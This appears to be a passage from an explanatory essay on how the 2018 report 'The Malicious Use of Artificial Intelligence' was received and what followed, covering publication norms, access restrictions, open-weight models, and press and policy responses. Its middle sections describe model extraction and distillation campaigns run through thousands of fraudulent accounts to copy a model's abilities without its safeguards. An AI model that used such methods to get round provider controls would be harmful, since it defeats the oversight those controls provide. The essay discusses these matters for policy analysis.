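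Academic bodies also took up the idea of considering harm before publication. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, called for impact assessment in peer review. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, Belfield, another of the 2018 report's authors, lists this call and GPT-2 among promising developments since the report's publication, but does not claim that the report caused either. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. This requirement applied too late to be the kind of assessment the report had proposed, because many researchers put their papers and code online before a conference reviews them.

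### Access without the model

Central access licensing lets people run a model on the provider's computers without receiving a copy of it. The provider can limit how fast they use it and forbid harmful uses in its terms. It can also charge enough to make mass attacks unprofitable, which the report compares to early proposals for a tax on email. In the phishing example in the first section, raising the cost of an automated message from ten cents to a dollar would raise the amount a victim must be worth to the attacker from 50 cents to $5. That is still only half of what a victim must be worth to the bulk phisher, and honest customers would also pay more.

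Companies already sold image recognition this way in 2018, so the report was recommending that others study an existing practice. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, over the internet, partly so that it could respond to misuse. Paid access of this kind has since become the usual way to use the leading closed models. It also helps companies keep their products from competitors, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the secrecy is for safety, an ambiguity the report had warned about.

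The arrangement fails if the model's weights (its trained parameters) leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

The 2018 report foresaw a less obvious weakness called model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the answers to reproduce its abilities. The report described this as inferring the model's parameters, but an attacker can copy the abilities without them. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can do it without permission.

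Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have in a few months. Limiting each account's usage would therefore do little to prevent distillation unless the provider could also tell which accounts were coordinated.

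Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse describes much larger campaigns. WDEZ reported that it names seven China-based laboratories and links the largest campaign to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) counts 151 million exchanges in that campaign, which targeted the step-by-step reasoning of two Claude models. Some of the laboratories passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and some bought transcripts from resellers.

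In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. If that reduction applied evenly to a campaign of 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would still remain. The upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in February.

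Anthropic lists illicit distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyberattacks and weapons development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since the copiers are its competitors. But it also has the security argument that a developer can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards.

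### Sharing with selected users

A sharing regime gives a hazardous capability only to parties who meet set criteria. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence suggests that members might need good information security and might have to accept random inspections by each other or by an outside agency. It compares this to the centres through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks. Members would study the capability together and publish it if they found no harm in doing so. OpenAI's partnerships during the release of GPT-2 were a small example, though they did not involve inspections.

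In one of the report's examples, trusted organisations share AI tools for attacking software so that they can look for flaws. Project Glasswing comes close to this. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and through the project gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

In November 2026 Anthropic made a similar division between two products. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, both are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This combines a sharing regime with central access, since even approved organisations do not receive the model's weights.

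These arrangements resemble the report's proposal, but this does not prove they came from it, even though Amodei and Clark helped write the report and later co-founded Anthropic. Well before 2018, security researchers were already warning software makers about flaws before telling the public.

The report imagined a group whose members might inspect each other, whereas Anthropic decides by itself who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral board choose who receives a model early. Otherwise, people who test it may keep quiet about its faults for fear of losing access. A board might also help smaller defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software, who may need the model more than a large company does but find it harder to prove that they can be trusted with it.

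### When publication helps defenders

Supporters of open publication reply that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat and learn to detect it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, defended the release of his team's language model on similar grounds.

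Shevlane and Dafoe trace this reasoning to computer security, where it often holds. Software makers can usually fix a flaw completely for all users within weeks. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less.

Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are similarly hard to fix. Because AI can imitate people, its misuse often exploits an otherwise useful social habit, such as recognising a colleague's voice. The 2018 report had given voice imitation as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, and by 2019 criminals had used it to pose as a company's chief executive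 on the phone.

Detecting such forgeries is only a partial solution. Software that looks for fake voices might have to monitor people's calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. When the Grover team removed all the articles its detector had caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could learn from many new examples.

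Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, so their conclusion does not settle whether a particular result should be published. But it complicates the report's third recommendation, to import good practices from computer security. Red teaming, in which developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, may transfer well to AI, but publishing a flaw after a short delay may not.

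They also argue that publication often adds little to defence, because large technology companies have enough researchers to make the same discoveries themselves. This argument is most convincing where a company does the defending, as when a social network removes fake accounts. It is less convincing where outsiders want to check the company, or where people need to try a tool to understand what it can do. Howard thought defences against disinformation would be stronger if everyone affected could work on them.

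### Open-weight models and concentrated power

The same disagreement continues over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should look at an open model's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, a model that only explains what a would-be attacker could find on the web has a small marginal risk. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly.

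Comparing a release with what is already available is useful, but the result depends on what counts as available. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a related problem with the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, which is that if every group reasons this way, they all publish. They therefore suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

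Comparing open and closed models by ability also leaves out how much control the provider keeps after release. The provider of a closed model can close a user's account, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Closing an account did not stop the surveillance system in Mali, for example, because the system did not need Claude to run.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models available to the public. This short gap supports the marginal-risk argument, since most of what a new open model can do is already for sale elsewhere, though with safeguards and monitoring. It also limits what a programme like Glasswing can achieve, because the selected organisations have perhaps months, and probably not years, to repair their software before anyone can download a model with similar abilities for free. Distillation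 may shorten that time, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, all publish open-weight models.

Restricting access also concentrates power in the organisations that run AI, which some people at the 2017 workshop considered the greatest danger. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists several risks of central access: a provider could behave like a monopolist, its staff could misuse the system, or someone could hide a backdoor in a model that customers cannot inspect. The report raises, but does not answer, the question of how users could tell whether a provider is malicious.

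Open-weight models reduce this dependence because people can test and adapt them without asking permission. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of languages with too little text to train a model from scratch, whose speakers can adapt an open model built for other languages. But power remains concentrated, because only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, and they can stop releasing them at any time. Outside inspection, which the report suggested for sharing regimes, could check a provider's conduct without giving everyone the model, but only if inspectors can publish their findings and the provider cannot dismiss them for it.

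## How the press, researchers and policymakers received the report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out on 21 February 2018. The Reuters story about it, Auchard's *Artificial Intelligence Raises Real Risks from Malicious Hackers, Rogue States*, was more alarming than the report. Auchard wrote that the misuse of AI posed "imminent threats" to digital, physical and political security, although the authors had called their work exploratory. He did mention the five-year limit, and ended with Brundage's remark that the authors had come away with "a lot more questions than answers".

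Some of the alarm came from the universities themselves. In its launch announcement, the University of Cambridge warned of a "clear and present danger" and forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and an unprecedented rise in the use of bots to manipulate elections and the news. It also called the report the first comprehensive analysis of AI misuse. It listed the four recommendations accurately, but only after these warnings.

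Auchard also wrote, incorrectly, that the report recommended regulating AI as a dual-use military and commercial technology. Its recommendation about dual use was that researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously, as the trade site Silicon UK correctly reported. The term may have caused the confusion, because in export law dual-use goods are those with both civilian and military uses, and governments often require a licence to sell them abroad. The report used the term more broadly and warned governments against controlling AI as they had once tried to control cryptography, so the Reuters story gave readers nearly the opposite of its advice.

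The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works with governments, responded the same day. Buerkli (2018), in *Impact Insight*, called the authors "absolutely right" and agreed that malicious uses of AI had received too little attention. He mainly concluded that governments should invest in their own knowledge of AI, which they would need either to guard against the technology or to use it. The centre had already argued this in its own report. Buerkli also thought AI offered governments huge opportunities, and quoted one of the 2018 report's authors, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, on AI's potential benefits.

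### The House of Lords and the British government

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reached Parliament within weeks, but too late to have much effect on a House of Lords inquiry into AI that had begun in June 2017 and was almost finished. The committee's staff consulted the report on 1 March 2018, and the committee ordered the printing of its own report 12 days later. That report, the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), came out on 16 April. It opens with a story about an ordinary day in a world full of AI, in which someone gets an email that appears to be from their partner, asking for bank login details. They decide it is probably fake, but wonder how the spammers copied the partner's writing style so well. A footnote cites the earlier report's warning that automation could increase the scale of spear phishing.

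In its chapter on criminal misuse, the committee discusses the same danger but cites written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute instead. In November 2017, before The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence came out, members had also visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which had helped to organise the Oxford workshop. Researchers there told them that AI researchers were often naive about how others might apply their work, and suggested that around 1% of research was too risky to publish.

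The committee put this suggestion to two specialists. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, agreed that researchers had a duty to avoid obvious misuse, but preferred principles and guidelines to fixed rules. He gave the example of 3D printing, which can be used to make illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London took the same view. He pointed to bug bounties, which software companies pay to people who report flaws, so that the companies can fix them before they become public. Both were answering the Cambridge researchers, but their reservations also apply to the 2018 report's ideas about withholding results. They challenge the report as a whole less, since it also avoided proposing fixed rules.

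The House of Lords committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants show that they understand how others might misuse it and explain how they will prevent this. The 2018 report had also asked researchers to think about misuse, but had not made it a condition of funding. The committee's proposal places the assessment at the start of a project, whereas the report had discussed assessing results before publication. Researchers can still change their plans when they apply for a grant, but they know less about what the work will produce than they would with a finished paper. The condition would not affect companies that pay for their own research, although the committee knew that some large corporations published theirs openly.

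The government replied on 28 June in a document also called *AI in the UK* (2018). UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the research councils, agreed with the recommendation but planned to rely on the ethical checks already in its peer review. The government also welcomed a request that its cybersecurity strategy cover AI's risks as well as its opportunities, and promised to consider it. It did not mention *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in either answer.

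### The US Congress

American lawmakers relied on the report more directly. Will Hurd, a Republican, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat, led a House subcommittee on information technology that held hearings on AI in 2018. In September they published a white paper about what they had learned. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) treats malicious use as one of AI's four main challenges, alongside job losses, privacy and bias. It cites the 2018 report twice, once for its prediction of how attacks will change unless defences improve and once for its three security domains.

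Hurd and Kelly went further than the report, writing that the United States had begun to see cyberattacks that used AI. They cited a *Wall Street Journal* item from November 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written in early 2018, said that no publicly documented case was known. British and American lawmakers also gave different accounts of the Black Hat survey. Hurd and Kelly, like the 2018 report, wrote that 62% of respondents expected such attacks within a year, whereas the House of Lords committee wrote that the 62% believed hackers were already using machine learning.

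Hurd and Kelly did not take up any of the report's recommendations. They proposed a response to each of the other three challenges: training for workers, a review of privacy law, and algorithms that outsiders can inspect. On malicious use, they wrote only that the government must consider possible harms and prepare to reduce them. They mainly asked for more spending on research and development, partly because they feared that China would overtake the United States. Their proposal most relevant to misuse was for the government to support common standards for measuring the safety and security of AI products.

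The authors worried about badly written rules, but neither group of lawmakers rushed to regulate AI in 2018. The House of Lords committee thought blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and the UK Government agreed. Hurd and Kelly wanted regulators to check first whether existing rules already covered the risks.

Belfield attributes some of the interest in the subject that spring to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and to the testimony that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then gave to Congress. Lawmakers might therefore have taken up manipulation and fake news in 2018 even without the report.

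### What Cambridge and Oxford claimed

British universities have a financial reason to show that their research influences policy, because public funding bodies assess their research every few years and use the results to help decide how much money each university receives. For the 2021 assessment, universities submitted case studies of how their work had affected the world outside academia. The case studies *Existential Risk*, from the University of Cambridge, and *AI*, from the University of Oxford, both list the 2018 report among the research behind their impact, but only Cambridge claims that the report had specific effects.

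One of these claims is that the House of Lords and "US Government Departments" cited the report. The British citation is the footnote about spear phishing. According to the University of Cambridge, the American citation is also a footnote, in a report on AI standards by a public-private partnership led by the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Neither footnote is evidence that the report changed policy. Cambridge does not mention *Rise of the Machines*, a better example because Hurd and Kelly used the report's argument as well as citing it.

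The report prompted a series of workshops on propaganda and disinformation, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organised with the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research agency. The report had recommended this kind of cooperation between officials and researchers, but the University of Cambridge does not name any policy that resulted.

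The University of Cambridge's boldest claim is that OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The results concerned GPT-2, and CSER is the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 2018 report had suggested investigating pre-publication risk assessment but had not included it in its four recommendations. OpenAI employees had also helped to write the report, so this was hardly outside advice. To support its claim, the university lists a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, but none from OpenAI.

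The case study also makes the report's method sound more formal than it was. The University of Cambridge says the report resulted from "structured expert elicitation", a way of consulting experts that controls for their biases, but the report describes a workshop followed by comments on a draft.

The University of Cambridge also claims influence on international bodies, but does not attribute it to the 2018 report. It says its researchers contributed to United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2018 and had a significant influence on the European Commission's White Paper on AI. The evidence it lists for the second claim is a copy of the advice it submitted, which shows what the researchers told the Commission but not whether the Commission acted on it.

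Oxford's case study is mostly about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. The university also links the House of Lords recommendation on research grants to Bostrom's testimony in October 2017 and to the Future of Humanity Institute's written evidence. The committee cites the written evidence, but for its description of spear phishing. Just before the recommendation, the committee discusses what it heard from the Cambridge researchers, Briers and Hankin. The institute may have helped persuade the committee, but the published text does not show that it did.

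The case studies are also a poor guide to what critics thought. The University of Cambridge reports praise from a UK minister, the commander of the Australian Defence College and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre, writes that experts in AI policy, cybersecurity and machine learning welcomed the report. Both the university and Belfield had reason to emphasise favourable responses. Some of the early publicity also came from organisations with links to the authors. For example, Cussins wrote about the report for the Future of Life Institute, which Cambridge lists among the organisations its centre has influenced.

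### The authors' later careers

Several authors later took jobs in which they could act on the report's ideas. Even in 2018, the report reached Congress partly through one of them, Jack Clark, who had testified for OpenAI at one of Hurd and Kelly's hearings. Hurd and Kelly introduce it as a report co-written by OpenAI and do not mention Oxford or Cambridge in the text.

Brundage left Oxford in August 2018, according to the dates in the university's case study, and joined OpenAI, where he worked on policy until October 2024. The case study still describes him as leading the Oxford researchers who contributed to an April 2020 OpenAI report on how AI developers could let others check their safety claims, for example through outside audits. Oxford counts OpenAI's promise to adopt several of the report's recommendations as part of the university's impact, although OpenAI was partly following the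 advice of its own employee.

Dario Amodei and Clark left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei became its chief executive, and Clark took charge of policy. Allan Dafoe, who had led Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, moved to Google DeepMind to work on governance and the safety of its most advanced models. Gregory Allen became director of strategy and policy at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

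Helen Toner joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and became a member of OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the company's staff threatened to resign, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

These careers put people who had thought about misuse in positions where they could act against it, but they are weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind. The organisers had chosen participants who already worked on AI, security or policy, and some of them would probably have risen to senior posts anyway. They may also have held the same views before they wrote the report, so Brundage, Clark and Amodei could have been acting on their earlier judgment when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. A decision by someone who had no part in writing the report,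 but cited it as a reason, would be better evidence of its influence. Hurd and Kelly come closest, but they used the report to describe the threat, not to choose a response.

The authors' new jobs also changed their incentives. When the report came out, Brundage worked at a university, and Amodei and Clark worked for a non-profit. Amodei and Clark later helped run a company that sells access to its models, so restricting a dangerous model can reduce its sales. Their experience may make them better judges of these risks than most outsiders, but outsiders now have more reason to check their claims.
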